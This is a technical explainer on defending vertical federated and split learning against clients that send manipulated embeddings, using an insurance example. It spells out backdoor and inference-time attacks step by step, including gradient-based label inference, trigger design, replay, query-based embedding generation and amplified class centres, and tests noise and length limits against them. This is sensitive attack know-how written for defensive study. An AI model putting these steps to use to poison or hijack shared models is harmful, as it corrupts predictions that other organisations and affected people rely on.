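# Noise, discretisation and top-k sparsification as defences against manipulated embeddings in split and federated learning

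## What clients send the server, and how defences are measured

In vertical federated learning, several organisations that hold different facts about the same people train one predictive model together. Each organisation keeps its records private, runs them through its own neural network, and sends only the output, a list of numbers called an embedding, to a central party that knows the correct answers and makes the predictions. Split learning, a related method, divides one neural network between machines, which also exchange embeddings. In both methods, the central party cannot check the embeddings against the underlying data, so an organisation can steer the prediction by altering the embeddings it sends. Researchers have tried to limit this manipulation by adding random noise to the embeddings, rounding every entry to one of a few values, or keeping only the largest entries.

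*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the setting with an insurance company that wants to predict how risky an applicant is. The insurer has labels recording how past customers turned out, but little information about anyone's health. A maker of wearable devices has activity data on the same people and a health centre has their medical records, but privacy law stops both from sharing the raw data. These two are the clients, and the insurer is the server. Papers on vertical federated learning usually call the clients passive parties and the server the active party.

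### One training step

Before training, the three companies match their records with private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that finds the people they have in common without revealing the rest. The insurer then picks an applicant and sends the applicant's ID to both clients.

The wearable maker looks up its features for that person, x₁, and runs them through its bottom model f₁ to get an embedding, E₁ = f₁(x₁). The health centre does the same and gets E₂ = f₂(x₂). In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, an embedding has 100 entries for tabular data and 512 for images. Both clients send their embeddings to the insurer, which joins them end to end (concatenation) and feeds the resulting vector to its top model F to get a prediction, ŷ = F(E₁, E₂). Some systems average the embeddings instead.

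The insurer compares ŷ with the true label y and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It adjusts the top model to lower the loss. It also works out, for each client, the returned gradient g₁ = ∂L/∂E₁, which has one entry for every entry of the embedding and gives the change in the loss if that entry rose slightly. The wearable maker receives g₁ and finishes the calculation with the chain rule:

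∂L/∂θ₁ = g₁ · ∂E₁/∂θ₁

θ₁ stands for the parameters of its bottom model, which it moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step uses a batch of people, and training makes many passes through the data. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), a standard survey of the field, describes essentially the same general procedure.

### Why the insurer cannot just drop a client

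When a new applicant arrives, the insurer runs the first half of the same procedure. It asks both clients for embeddings, joins them and uses the top model to get a prediction. This step uses no label or gradient, but both clients still have to take part because the top model's input includes an embedding from each.

This dependence causes problems even when every client is honest. *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (Valdeira, Wang and Chi, 2024) gives an example in which three clients each hold data on a random half of the people, so a standard model can use only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the records. If a client leaves after training, the model becomes unusable. Excluding a client suspected of cheating creates the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it typically means rebuilding the system from scratch.

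The server can avoid this if it plans ahead before training. *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties* (2023) proposes party-wise dropout, in which the server omits clients' embeddings at random during training so that the top model never depends wholly on any one of them. Valdeira and colleagues average whichever embeddings arrive, so the top model's input stays the same size however many clients take part. Most systems in the security literature do neither, which is why much of the work on defences aims to make a bad embedding harmless without removing the client that sent it.

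### Neighbouring arrangements

*HASSLE* (2025) explains the main division using a table of data in which each row is a person and each column a feature. Cutting the table into vertical strips gives the insurer's situation. Cutting it into horizontal strips gives horizontal federated learning, where each client has complete records, including labels, for different people. Each client can therefore train a whole model by itself and send the server model updates instead of embeddings. The server combines these updates into a shared model.

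Split learning originally had a different aim, to spare weak devices from running a large network. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, distinguish its variants by how the clients coordinate. Clients in the sequential form train one after another, each handing its part of the network to the next, while those in the parallel form all train at once. In split federated learning, a server also periodically averages the clients' parts and sends the average back.

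| Arrangement | Typical division of data | What a client sends up | What comes back down | Who must join a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal federated learning | Different people, same features | Model updates | A combined model | One client alone |
| Vertical federated learning | Same people, different features | Embeddings | Gradients for its embeddings | The server and every client |
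| Sequential split learning | Different people, same features | Embeddings, when its turn comes | Gradients for its embeddings | The server and one client |
| Parallel split learning | Different people, same features | Embeddings, at the same time as the others | Gradients for its embeddings | The server and one client |
| Split federated learning | Different people, same features | Embeddings, and now and then its part of the model | Gradients, and now and then an averaged part | The server and one client |

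Split learning can also be used when clients hold different features of the same records. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) calls this vertical split learning. It also describes a U-shaped form in which the client keeps the last layers as well as the first, so that the final output stays with the client.

Authors use these names inconsistently. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a well-known attack on "vertical split learning". *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against that attack but calls the setting "split learning", which it distinguishes from vertical federated learning, although its clients hold different features of the same samples and its server holds the labels. The names of subtypes also vary in meaning. The 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues reserves "splitVFL" for systems whose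 top model has trainable parameters and "aggVFL" for those that only aggregate. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey but uses the two terms to distinguish whether the server has features of its own. It is safer to check who holds the labels and what the parties send each other than to rely on a paper's title.

### What the attacker can do

The usual attacker is a single client that can send any vector in place of its true embedding during training, at inference, or both. In a backdoor attack, it does both. The client first trains the model to associate a trigger, some fixed pattern, with a chosen class, and later adds the trigger to the embedding of anyone it wants in that class. Other attackers send their true embeddings during training and manipulate them only at inference. In the insurance case, a corrupt wearable maker could get an ineligible applicant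 approved.

The attacker sees its own data, its own bottom model and the gradients that come back, but not the labels or the top model. Most published attacks assume the attacker has a little more information. Liu, Lou and colleagues assume it knows one labelled example per class. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers one attacker who knows about 1% of the labels and another who can read the top model's output probabilities.

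Researchers disagree about whether such help is realistic. Zhao and colleagues point out that the insurer has no obligation to tell the wearable maker how many classes there are, let alone what they mean, and argue that none of the attacks they reviewed is feasible without such knowledge. Liu, Lou and colleagues reply in effect that partners commonly share a few examples before they start a joint project. I find the second view plausible for many commercial partnerships, but it means that published success rates apply to a fairly well-informed attacker.

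The defender is the server, which sees every client's embeddings and can change them before they reach the top model. It can also change the gradients before sending them back. It does not know which client is malicious or what the attacker's target class is, and it may have no embeddings it can trust as clean. Noise, rounding and sparsification require none of this, which is a large part of their appeal.

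### Counting success

Suppose the insurer sorts applicants into four risk bands, A to D, and tests its model on 1,000 people, 250 from each band. Without an attack, the model places 800 of them correctly, so its main-task accuracy is 80%. The wearable maker wants the model to place people in band A, the cheapest. The table shows results for the 750 applicants who belong in other bands (the numbers are invented).

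| | Land in A | Land in their correct band | Land in another wrong band |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60 | 595 | 95 |
| Attack, no defence | 675 | 60 | 15 |
| Attack, with a defence | 150 | 375 | 225 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of manipulated samples that the model assigns to the target class. Here it is 675 out of 750, or 90%, and the defence lowers it to 20%. The baseline ASR is 8%, because the model would have misclassified 60 of these people as A without the attack. So the attack added 82 percentage points and the defence removed 70 of them. Strictly, the baseline should come from the defended model, since a defence can also change how the model classifies applicants whose data was not manipulated.

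Utility recovery is the share of manipulated samples that get their correct label once the defence is in place. Here it is 375 out of 750, or 50%. Another 225 applicants are no longer in the attacker's band but are still in a wrong one, and the ASR does not show these errors. A full account would also include the defended model's accuracy on untouched applicants. If that were 74%, the defence would have lowered accuracy on those applicants by six points.

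Studies differ in which people they count, and this changes the baseline considerably. The formula in Qiu and colleagues divides by the whole test set, including people who already belong in the target class. If the insurer's model correctly places 205 of the 250 true A applicants, that formula gives a baseline of 265 out of 1,000, or 26.5%, for the same model and attack.

An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. On Criteo, a two-class dataset about clicks on advertisements, Liu, Lou and colleagues report rates between 99.9% and 100% for all four attacks they compare, but give no baseline. Their other figures suggest that it was high. For the three attacks that plant a trigger, the models correctly classified over 99% of target-class records in training but only 77.5% of test records overall, as one would expect from a model that already favours the target class. Some of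 the reported success was probably not due to the attacks.

Zhao and colleagues use a definition whose baseline can be calculated in advance. For each true class, they take the share of samples classified as the target class, then average those shares over all C classes. When comparing defences, they also average over every possible target. If the manipulation has no effect, each sample is assigned to exactly one class, so the shares for any true class add up to 1 across the targets and the final average is 1/C, however good the model is. That is 50% for two classes, 25% for four and 5.6% for eighteen.

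This is how a defence that wrecks the model can pass for a success. An insurer whose model put every applicant in band C would have an ASR of zero for band A. Something close to this happened in the benchmark on KUHAR, a dataset with 18 classes, where a defence called VFLIP cut the average ASR from 20.48% to 6.18%, nearly the 5.6% of an attack that does nothing. Main-task accuracy fell from 62.81% to 0.31%. Utility recovery gives the game away, at 0.32%, against 27.20% with no defence at all. (Zhao and colleagues compute both of these measures as macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over classes, so that a large class cannot hide failure on small ones.)

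### Three operations, two places

The noise defence adds a small random number to each entry of an embedding. Discretisation replaces each entry with the nearest of a few allowed values, so with steps of 0.5 the embedding (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, −0.6) becomes (1, 0, 0.5, −0.5). Top-k sparsification keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2 the same embedding becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.6).

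None of these three techniques began as a defence against manipulation. The 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues lists differential privacy, which usually adds noise, and gradient discretisation as tools for protecting private data. It treats compression as a way to reduce the load on slow links between distant companies. Later work also used compression for privacy. *KDk* (2024) compares noisy gradients, gradient compression and a rounding method called DiscreteSGD with its own method for hiding labels from a prying client.

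To protect its data from a prying server, a client can add noise to its embedding before sending it. A malicious client will skip that step, so to defend against manipulation, the server has to add the noise itself after the embedding arrives. In Dou and colleagues' differential-privacy comparison, for example, the server adds Gaussian noise to the combined embeddings during training.

The server can apply a defence to the embeddings it receives from clients or to the gradients it returns. Clients send embeddings during training and at every prediction, so a defence applied to them can alter the manipulated vector itself. The server returns gradients only during training. Altering them may make it harder for the attacker to infer labels or train its bottom model, but it doesn't change the manipulated vector that the top model receives at prediction.

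## How a client changes a prediction by changing its embedding

Suppose the insurer uses the simplest possible top model. It multiplies each entry of the wearable maker's embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds whatever the health centre's embedding contributes. A positive total means "approve". The score is

s = w · e + b

where e is the wearable maker's embedding, w holds the weights that the insurer has learned for it, and b is the health centre's contribution. Take w = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and an applicant with b = −1.05 and an honest embedding of e = (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1). The embedding contributes 0.45 − 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the score is −1.00 and the insurer rejects the applicant.

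Now the wearable maker adds 1.2 to the first two entries and sends (2.1, 0.8, 0.2, −0.1). The embedding contributes 1.85, which outweighs the health centre's unchanged contribution of −1.05. The score becomes +0.80, and the insurer approves.

The added pattern, t = (1.2, 1.2, 0, 0), raises any applicant's score by w · t = 1.80. To restore the rejection, a defence has to remove at least 0.80 of this increase without pushing honest applicants across the decision threshold. The wearable maker cannot see w, so it does not know in advance which patterns will work. It can either train the server to respond to a pattern it chooses or find embeddings to which the server already responds.

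### Training the server to respond to a trigger

VILLAIN trains the server to respond to a trigger that the client adds to its embeddings. The client cannot change anyone's label, so it has to add the trigger to the embeddings of people whom the insurer has already labelled "approve". If the trigger keeps appearing with that label, training makes the server more responsive to it, which in the example means a larger w · t. The attacker therefore needs to find out which training samples belong to the target class, here "approve". Bai and colleagues assume that it knows one of them, and it uses the returned gradients to find more.

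The example shows why this works. Let the insurer turn its score into a probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and train with the usual cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for people labelled "approve" and y = 0 for the rest, the gradient that comes back to the wearable maker is

g = (p − y) w

so its length grows with the server's error. For the rejected applicant above, p is 0.27 and the gradient is 0.27 times as long as w. The next time that applicant comes up in training, the wearable maker sends the embedding of the customer it knows to be approved, say (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The score rises to +0.80 and p to 0.69, so the gradient becomes 2.6 times as long. For someone with the label "approve" and an honest score of +1.30, the same swap might raise the score to +1.65, and the gradient would shrink by a quarter.

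In VILLAIN, the attacker tests whether a sample belongs to the target class by replacing its embedding with one from a sample already assigned to that class. The attacker assigns the new sample to the class if the swap does not lengthen the gradient beyond a set ratio and the gradient for the honest embedding was already short, a sign that the server was confident about that sample. The replacements come from a growing pool, so that the attacker does not keep sending the same vector. The attacker waits until after the first several passes through the data to begin swapping, because gradients are unstable early on, and trains a small classifier on its own embeddings to pick promising candidates. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it swaps only 14 samples in each batch of 128.

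VILLAIN then adds the trigger to the embeddings of those samples. The trigger covers the entries whose values vary most from person to person, where the server is less likely to detect a change. Its pattern repeats two positive values followed by two negative ones, each of size βδ, where δ is the average standard deviation of the chosen entries and β is 0.4 by default. Because this change is small, VILLAIN relies on training to make the server respond to it.

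During training, the attacker also deletes random entries of the trigger and multiplies the whole trigger by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2. Bai and colleagues do this to keep the server from overfitting to one exact pattern. It probably also makes the attack harder to disrupt, because the server learns to respond to incomplete and rescaled triggers, which are roughly what sparsification or noise would leave.

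Bai and colleagues tested their attack with two clients, each holding half the features, and with 1% of the training samples poisoned. They report attack success rates of 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 97.8% on bank-marketing records and 100% on a credit dataset. The attack lowered main-task accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. Its success depended heavily on the design of the trigger. With the same label inference, a simpler trigger that overwrote embedding entries with a fixed pattern, without randomisation, reached only 23.7% on CIFAR-10.

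The attack weakens when the features are split among more clients. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 98.6% with four clients, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. With more clients, the attacker controls less of the top model's input and is worse at finding target-class samples. Its label-inference accuracy fell from 96% with two clients to 65% with sixteen.

Liu, Lou and colleagues got a very different result with their own version of VILLAIN. With four clients on CIFAR-10, its ASR was 7.9%, no better than chance for ten classes. The most likely reason is that label inference succeeded only 21% of the time in their tests, compared with 91% in Bai and colleagues' four-client experiment. Liu, Lou and colleagues also used much smaller bottom models, whose embeddings may separate the classes less cleanly.

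A server could therefore stop VILLAIN without changing the embeddings, by making the gradients it returns uninformative. It might need to do this only briefly, because Zhao and colleagues found that gradients separate the classes well only early in training, and VILLAIN cannot use the very first passes. Once the server has learned the trigger, a defence has to disrupt the trigger in the embeddings themselves.

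### Other triggers

The returned gradient's direction, like its length, can reveal labels. In the example, g points the same way as w for everyone labelled "reject" and the opposite way for everyone labelled "approve". *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this in an attack called BadVFL, a name another group gave to a different attack. In each batch, the attacker replaces its features for five random samples with those of one known target-class sample. It then compares each returned gradient with that of the known sample, and treats a cosine similarity above 0.6 as a match. *HASSLE* also infers labels from gradient direction.

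BadVFL puts its trigger in the client's raw data instead of the embedding. For CIFAR-10, the trigger is a white 4×4-pixel square. Before adding the square to the samples it has found, the attacker replaces its part of each image with its part of another image chosen at random. On the attacker's side, these samples then have only the square and the label in common, so the server has little else to learn from. With two parties each holding half of every image and 1% of the samples poisoned, the attack success rate was 95.0% on CIFAR-10.

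Xuan and colleagues compared this with an older method, gradient replacement, in which the attacking client alters what its own bottom model learns. The client puts a trigger in some of its inputs and sends the resulting embeddings. It then replaces the gradients returned for those samples with the gradient of a known target-class sample and updates its model. The bottom model gradually learns to turn any input with the trigger into an embedding that resembles the target class. The method reached an ASR of 44.1% on CIFAR-10 and 19.2% on ImageNet, a larger image collection. Xuan and colleagues blame these results on the method's heavy dependence on which target sample the attacker knows and its neglect of the other party's features.

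*Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LFBA, an attack that gathers its poison samples using gradients alone. Zhao and colleagues still list it among the attacks that need some knowledge of the target class. This is reasonable, because similar gradients can show that a group of applicants belongs together but not that the insurer approved them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant a separate trigger for each group and find out after deployment what each one does.

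LFBA also shows how much these attacks depend on good labels. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the labels available to it on Vehicle, a three-class dataset, a 20% drop in label quality could lower the ASR by more than 25%. A defence may therefore help by making label inference less accurate, even if it cannot prevent it. But on a set of satellite images, LFBA failed even with perfect labels, so a low ASR does not always mean that the attacker guessed the labels badly.

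On the same satellite images, triggers placed in the embedding worked better than triggers placed in the raw data. This was true with two clients, where the attacker supplied half of the top model's input, and with sixteen, where the attacker supplied 6.25%. This is probably because a trigger in the raw data has to pass through the bottom model, which weakens it before it reaches the server.

Two newer attacks that act directly on embeddings are LMP and PMP, which Liu, Lyu, Ren and Cui published in November 2025. Both use a different trigger for each target class and put no limit on its size. They do not infer labels from gradients or embeddings, and instead assume that the attacker already knows some samples from the target class. Noise on the returned gradients would therefore not stop the attacker from choosing which samples to poison. Zhao and colleagues ran both attacks without a defence:

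| Dataset | Clients | Baseline ASR | LMP | PMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10% | 92.0% | 49.6% |
| Satellite | 16 | 25% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6% | 36.4% | 42.5% |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 50% | 100.0% | 94.3% |

LMP was among the strongest attacks in that comparison, where several others did far worse than first reported. PMP barely beat the baseline on Satellite. It did better than LMP on KUHAR but cut main-task accuracy from 62.9% to 40.5%, a loss an insurer would surely notice.

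### Reusing and improving real embeddings

An attacker doesn't need a trigger if it already has an embedding that produces the prediction it wants. In the replay attack of Qiu and colleagues, the client behaves honestly during training. Afterwards it finds people whom the server assigns to the target class with high confidence and stores their embeddings. When it wants someone else assigned to that class, it sends one of the stored embeddings instead of that person's own.

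In the example, the client can send the approved customer's embedding from earlier, (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), for the rejected applicant. It contributes 1.85 and gives a score of +0.80, as the trigger did. But it is much less conspicuous, because its length is 1.54, compared with 2.26 for the embedding with the trigger and 1.01 for the applicant's own.

Replay is hard to defend against because the stored embedding is genuine. If the server adds noise to embeddings or rounds them, it treats the replayed copy and the original customer's embedding alike, so a treatment harsh enough to ruin the copy will tend to ruin the original too. The server's best evidence of a replay is a mismatch between the embedding and what the health centre has sent about the same applicant. Even this may not help when there are only two parties because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the server cannot tell which of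 two conflicting embeddings is false.

Their generation attack tries to build something stronger than any real embedding. The attacker starts with a vector of zeros. It picks an entry, raises it by 0.01 and then lowers it by 0.01, and watches how the server's output probabilities change. From the difference it estimates the slope for that entry:

slope ≈ [ℓ(v + h·uᵢ) − ℓ(v − h·uᵢ)] / 2h

Here v is the vector the attacker is building, h is 0.01, and uᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The loss ℓ is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the target class. The attacker subtracts the slope from entry i of v, then repeats the process with another entry. In the insurance example, the slopes would be proportional to the hidden weights, so the attacker would in effect learn w.

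Qiu and colleagues allow the attacker 300 queries, enough for 150 adjustments to an embedding of 16 entries. A loan applicant may get only one try in a given period, so the attacker makes these queries beforehand. It builds one vector for each pair of original and target class, which it can then use on anyone in the original class.

Both attacks need the output probabilities, which the server might not share. An attacker without them can train its own imitation of the top model, using known labels for about 1% of the samples, and then use the imitation to pick or build its embedding. This attack is weaker because the imitation uses only the attacker's features, but it still works well when the attacker has more than half the features, or more than 30% on two-class tasks.

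Qiu and colleagues tested these attacks with two parties, one of which held the labels, and varied the attacker's share of the features. Given the output probabilities, the generation attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 99% on three two-class datasets once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. About half of these successes would probably have occurred without the attack, because the ASR formula counts people who already belong in the target class and the classes were balanced. On facial expressions, the attack reached 99% only when the attacker held 90% of the features.

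Poisoning helps an attacker that holds a smaller share of the features. The client draws a random noise vector and, during training, adds it to the embeddings of 1% of the target-class samples, or 50 images on CIFAR-10. The vector rarely works as a trigger by itself, but it makes the server more sensitive to the attacker's input and gives the generation attack a better starting point than zero. With half the features on CIFAR-10, poisoning raised the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 60% to over 90% for generation and from 30% to 47% for replay. On one two-class task, an attacker with 10% of the features reached an ASR close to 90%.

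Adding more parties did not weaken these attacks, but it badly weakened VILLAIN. The results probably differ because the experiments divided the features differently. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share at 10% and gave each new party 10% from the share of the party with the labels. As that party's share fell from 90% to 10%, it lost influence and the attacker gained it. The number of clients is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless one also knows which parties hold the informative features.

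*VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer attack that needs even less from the server. It assumes that the attacker sees only the final predicted labels, without probabilities, and that the server screens embeddings for anomalies. The attacker first submits a small, varied set of honest samples and uses the returned predictions to train imitations of the prediction model and the anomaly detector. It then alters its raw inputs for the remaining samples until they fool the imitation model without being flagged by the imitation detector. With VGG13, an image network, the attack achieved an ASR of 90.4%, while none of four earlier attacks exceeded 49.6%. Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to the way the earlier attacks optimise embeddings until they look nothing like normal ones.

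### Sending the average of the target class

The triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues needs no feedback at prediction time. The client trains honestly and records its embeddings. A well-trained bottom model gives people in the same class similar embeddings, so the embeddings form clusters. One labelled example per class is enough to tell the clusters apart. The client calculates the centre of the target class's cluster, multiplies it by an amplification factor η, adds a little random noise, and sends the result whenever it wants the model to predict that class.

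Amplifying the embedding offsets the influence of the honest clients. Suppose the centre of the "approve" cluster is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Sent for the rejected applicant, it contributes 0.90 and gives a score of −0.15, so the insurer still rejects the applicant. This falls short because the centre represents an average approved customer, who is less clear-cut than the high-confidence one a replay attacker would choose. Multiplying the embedding by η = 1.5 raises the contribution to 1.35 and the score to +0.30, so the insurer approves.

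Liu, Lou and colleagues recommend setting η slightly above the number of honest clients per attacker. With four clients, one of them the attacker, the attacker would send an embedding more than three times as large as the class average. The attack's success rate typically drops sharply once η exceeds twice the recommended value, partly because an oversized embedding can push the prediction into a wrong class other than the one the attacker intended.

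In tests with four clients, one of them the attacker, the ASR was 94.0% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85.1% on CIFAR-10. It declined slowly as clients were added, to 70.8% with 28 clients on MNIST and 54.3% with 32 on CINIC-10, another ten-class image set. These rates varied a lot from run to run, but all were well above the roughly 10% expected without an attack.

Label inference was as poor here as in their tests of VILLAIN, at about 21% on CIFAR-10, but this hardly mattered because the attacker only needs a roughly correct centre for one class and never has to change what the server's model learns. A defence against this attack therefore cannot rely on hiding labels or cleaning up the training phase. It also cannot do much about the clusters, because the server needs them to make accurate predictions.

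Adding small amounts of noise to the embeddings also looks unpromising. The attacker already adds noise so that the server does not see the same vector twice, and Liu, Lou and colleagues found that moderate noise significantly raised the attack success rate, while large amounts lowered it. Limiting the size of embeddings looks more promising because the attack relies on large ones. The server could shrink any embedding that is unusually large for the client that sent it.

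The table compares what the attacks require beyond an ordinary client's role in training and prediction. Every attack that trains the server or the client's model on a trigger requires tampering with training, and most of these also require gradients that reveal labels. The attacks that do not alter training require either access to the server's outputs or an unusually large embedding.

| Attack | Gradients that reveal labels | Poisoned training phase | Large embedding | Access to outputs |
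|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive trigger (VILLAIN) | Yes | Yes | No, each chosen entry moves by about 0.4 standard deviations | No |
| Trigger in the raw data (BadVFL) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient replacement | Yes, from a known target-class sample | Yes, of the client's own model | No | No |
| LMP and PMP | No, the attacker already knows some labels | Yes | Allowed, with no set limit | No |
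| Replay | No | Optional | No | Probabilities, or about 1% of labels instead |
| Generation | No | Optional | Allowed, with no set limit | Probabilities, or about 1% of labels instead |
| Altered inputs at prediction (VTarbel) | No | No | No, it has to look normal | Predicted labels only |
| Triggerless replacement | No | No | Yes, when there are several honest clients | No |

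## Adding noise to embeddings, and limiting their size

To force an approval, the wearable maker has to send an embedding that outweighs the health centre's contribution. The insurer can make this harder by adding random noise to the embedding, limiting its length, or both.

The insurer adds noise by replacing the embedding e with e + n, where n holds one random number for each entry of e. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation σ sets its size, and about 95% of values fall within 2σ of zero. Laplace noise has density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b) and a standard deviation of about 1.41b. It has a sharper peak at zero and produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

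The insurer multiplies the wearable maker's four entries by w = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), so the noise moves the score by w · n. If the noise is Gaussian, so is this movement, and its standard deviation is

σ × √(0.5² + 1² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.58σ

Without noise, the rejected applicant's honest embedding scores −1.00 and the one with the trigger scores +0.80. Noise spreads the scores around these values but doesn't change their averages. At σ = 1, the probability that the insurer approves the embedding with the trigger is Φ(0.80/1.58), or 69%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The probability that it correctly rejects the honest embedding is Φ(1.00/1.58), or 74%.

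| Noise σ | Trigger succeeds | Doubled trigger succeeds | Honest embedding correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | over 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 69% | 95% | 74% |
| 2 | 60% | 79% | 62% |

At σ = 1, the insurer would approve this applicant 26% of the time without an attack, so the trigger adds only 43 percentage points. The attacker can double the trigger to recover much of the effect it loses to the noise, raising the average score to +2.60, but the insurer has no similar way to offset the noise for honest applicants.

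The insurer also doesn't know which client is malicious, so it has to add noise to both embeddings. If the health centre's noise spreads the score as much as the other client's noise does, the total spread is 2.24σ. At σ = 1, the original trigger then succeeds 64% of the time, and the insurer correctly rejects the honest embedding only 67% of the time.

Longer embeddings favour the attacker further, because independent noise partly cancels when the server sums many entries, while a trigger's changes can all go in the same direction. VILLAIN's trigger shifts each chosen entry by 0.4δ, where δ is the typical standard deviation of those entries. Suppose the trigger covers a whole 64-entry embedding and the server has learned weights that match its signs. The shifts then add up to 25.6δ, while noise with standard deviation σ per entry has a standard deviation of 8σ in the same sum. Even if the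 noise is as large as the natural variation (σ = δ), the trigger's effect is 3.2 times the noise's standard deviation.

### Who adds the noise, and when

In much of the research on noisy embeddings, clients add the noise themselves to stop the server from reconstructing their private data. Titcombe, Hall and colleagues, in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, found that this made reconstruction much less effective on MNIST with an acceptable loss of accuracy. *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) tested Gaussian noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.5 on five datasets. More noise protected the data better but reduced model quality. *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (2023) compared noise at different layers of the client's network and found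 the best balance between accuracy and data leakage at the split layer, whose output is the embedding.

We can conclude little from these results about a malicious client, which can leave the noise out. Noise from the honest clients could even help a malicious client. If the health centre sends noisy embeddings and the wearable maker sends clean ones, training will tend to give the wearable maker more weight.

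If the server adds noise only during training, as in Dou and colleagues' differential-privacy comparison, the noise can make a trigger harder to learn, but the manipulated embedding still reaches the top model unchanged at prediction time. Adding noise only at prediction time does disturb that embedding, but it reduces accuracy more because the top model was not trained on noisy inputs.

Adding noise during both training and inference lets the model adapt to it. *COMSPLIT* (2024), a design for devices that send embeddings over unreliable wireless links, adds a Gaussian noise layer during training so that the server's part of the network learns to handle distorted embeddings. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) added Gaussian noise during both training and inference. Accuracy fell severely without adaptation, but the paper's method, SALT, kept it high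 across a wide range of noise strengths.

Neither work included a malicious client. With one, the server would probably have learned to recognise the client's trigger despite the noise, because the poisoned samples go through the same noisy training. For attacks that do not interfere with training, such as replay and the triggerless attack, the adaptation restores accuracy without teaching the model anything about the manipulation.

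### Why privacy noise needs a length limit

Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's record with another's should barely change the probability of any output. For Laplace noise, the probabilities may differ by a factor of at most exp(ε), so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The noise scale that achieves this is

b = Δ/ε

where Δ is the largest change that the replacement can cause in the embedding, measured by adding up the absolute changes in its entries. A neural network's output often has no maximum size, in which case Δ has no limit and no finite amount of noise is enough. The usual solution is to shrink any embedding that exceeds a limit C before adding the noise. Two embeddings within the limit can differ by at most 2C, so Δ = 2C.

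The absolute values of the honest applicant's entries add up to 1.6. With C = 1.6 and ε = 1, b is 3.2 and the score's standard deviation is about 7.2, so the insurer's decision is little better than chance. With ε = 10, which gives much weaker privacy, the standard deviation falls to about 0.72, and the insurer correctly rejects the honest applicant a little over 90% of the time.

In this example, limiting the embedding's size (clipping) protects against the trigger better than adding noise does. The absolute values in the manipulated embedding add up to 3.2, so the insurer halves every entry, and the score falls from +0.80 to −0.125. Without noise, the attack would fail every time. With the noise for ε = 10, it succeeds about two times in five, because noise can push a score just below the threshold back over it. Clipping without noise may therefore be a better defence against manipulation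 than using both. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, so it gives only weak protection against a client that can alter many.

### Limiting length on its own

The server can limit an embedding's Euclidean length by clipping, which shrinks only embeddings that exceed the limit, or by normalisation, which in its simplest form rescales every embedding to the same length.

The manipulated embedding has length 2.26. If the insurer shrinks it to the honest embedding's length of 1.01, its contribution to the score drops from 1.85 to 0.83 and the score becomes −0.22, so the attack fails. But the wearable maker chose this trigger without knowing w. An attacker who knows w can send (0.32, 0.64, 0.32, 0.64), which also has length 1.01 but points in the direction that raises the score fastest. It contributes 1.60 and the score becomes +0.55, so the attack succeeds.

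A replay attacker does not need to know w. The approved customer's embedding, (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), still scores +0.16 after the insurer shrinks it to length 1.01. The limit would not stop the triggerless attack here either. The average embedding of the "approve" class has length 0.73, so the attacker can amplify it to 1.01 and score +0.20. With normalisation, the attacker would not even need to amplify it, because the insurer's own rescaling would. The limit would matter more with several honest clients, because the attacker would then need an embedding several times longer than the average.

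The limit is also hard to choose, because it has to be below 1.28 to stop the original trigger, but the approved customer's honest embedding has length 1.54. Any limit that stops the trigger therefore weakens genuine evidence in favour of good applicants and could cause the insurer to reject borderline ones. Retraining the top model with the limit in place might repair some of this damage, but it could also give larger weights to the attacker's entries.

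Still, a length limit provides a guarantee that noise alone does not. With a limit C, the client can contribute at most C times the length of w, here 1.01 × 1.58 = 1.60. If the health centre's contribution is below −1.60, nothing the wearable maker sends can get that applicant approved. The guarantee covers fewer people when the malicious client holds more informative features, because the top model then gives that client's entries larger weights.

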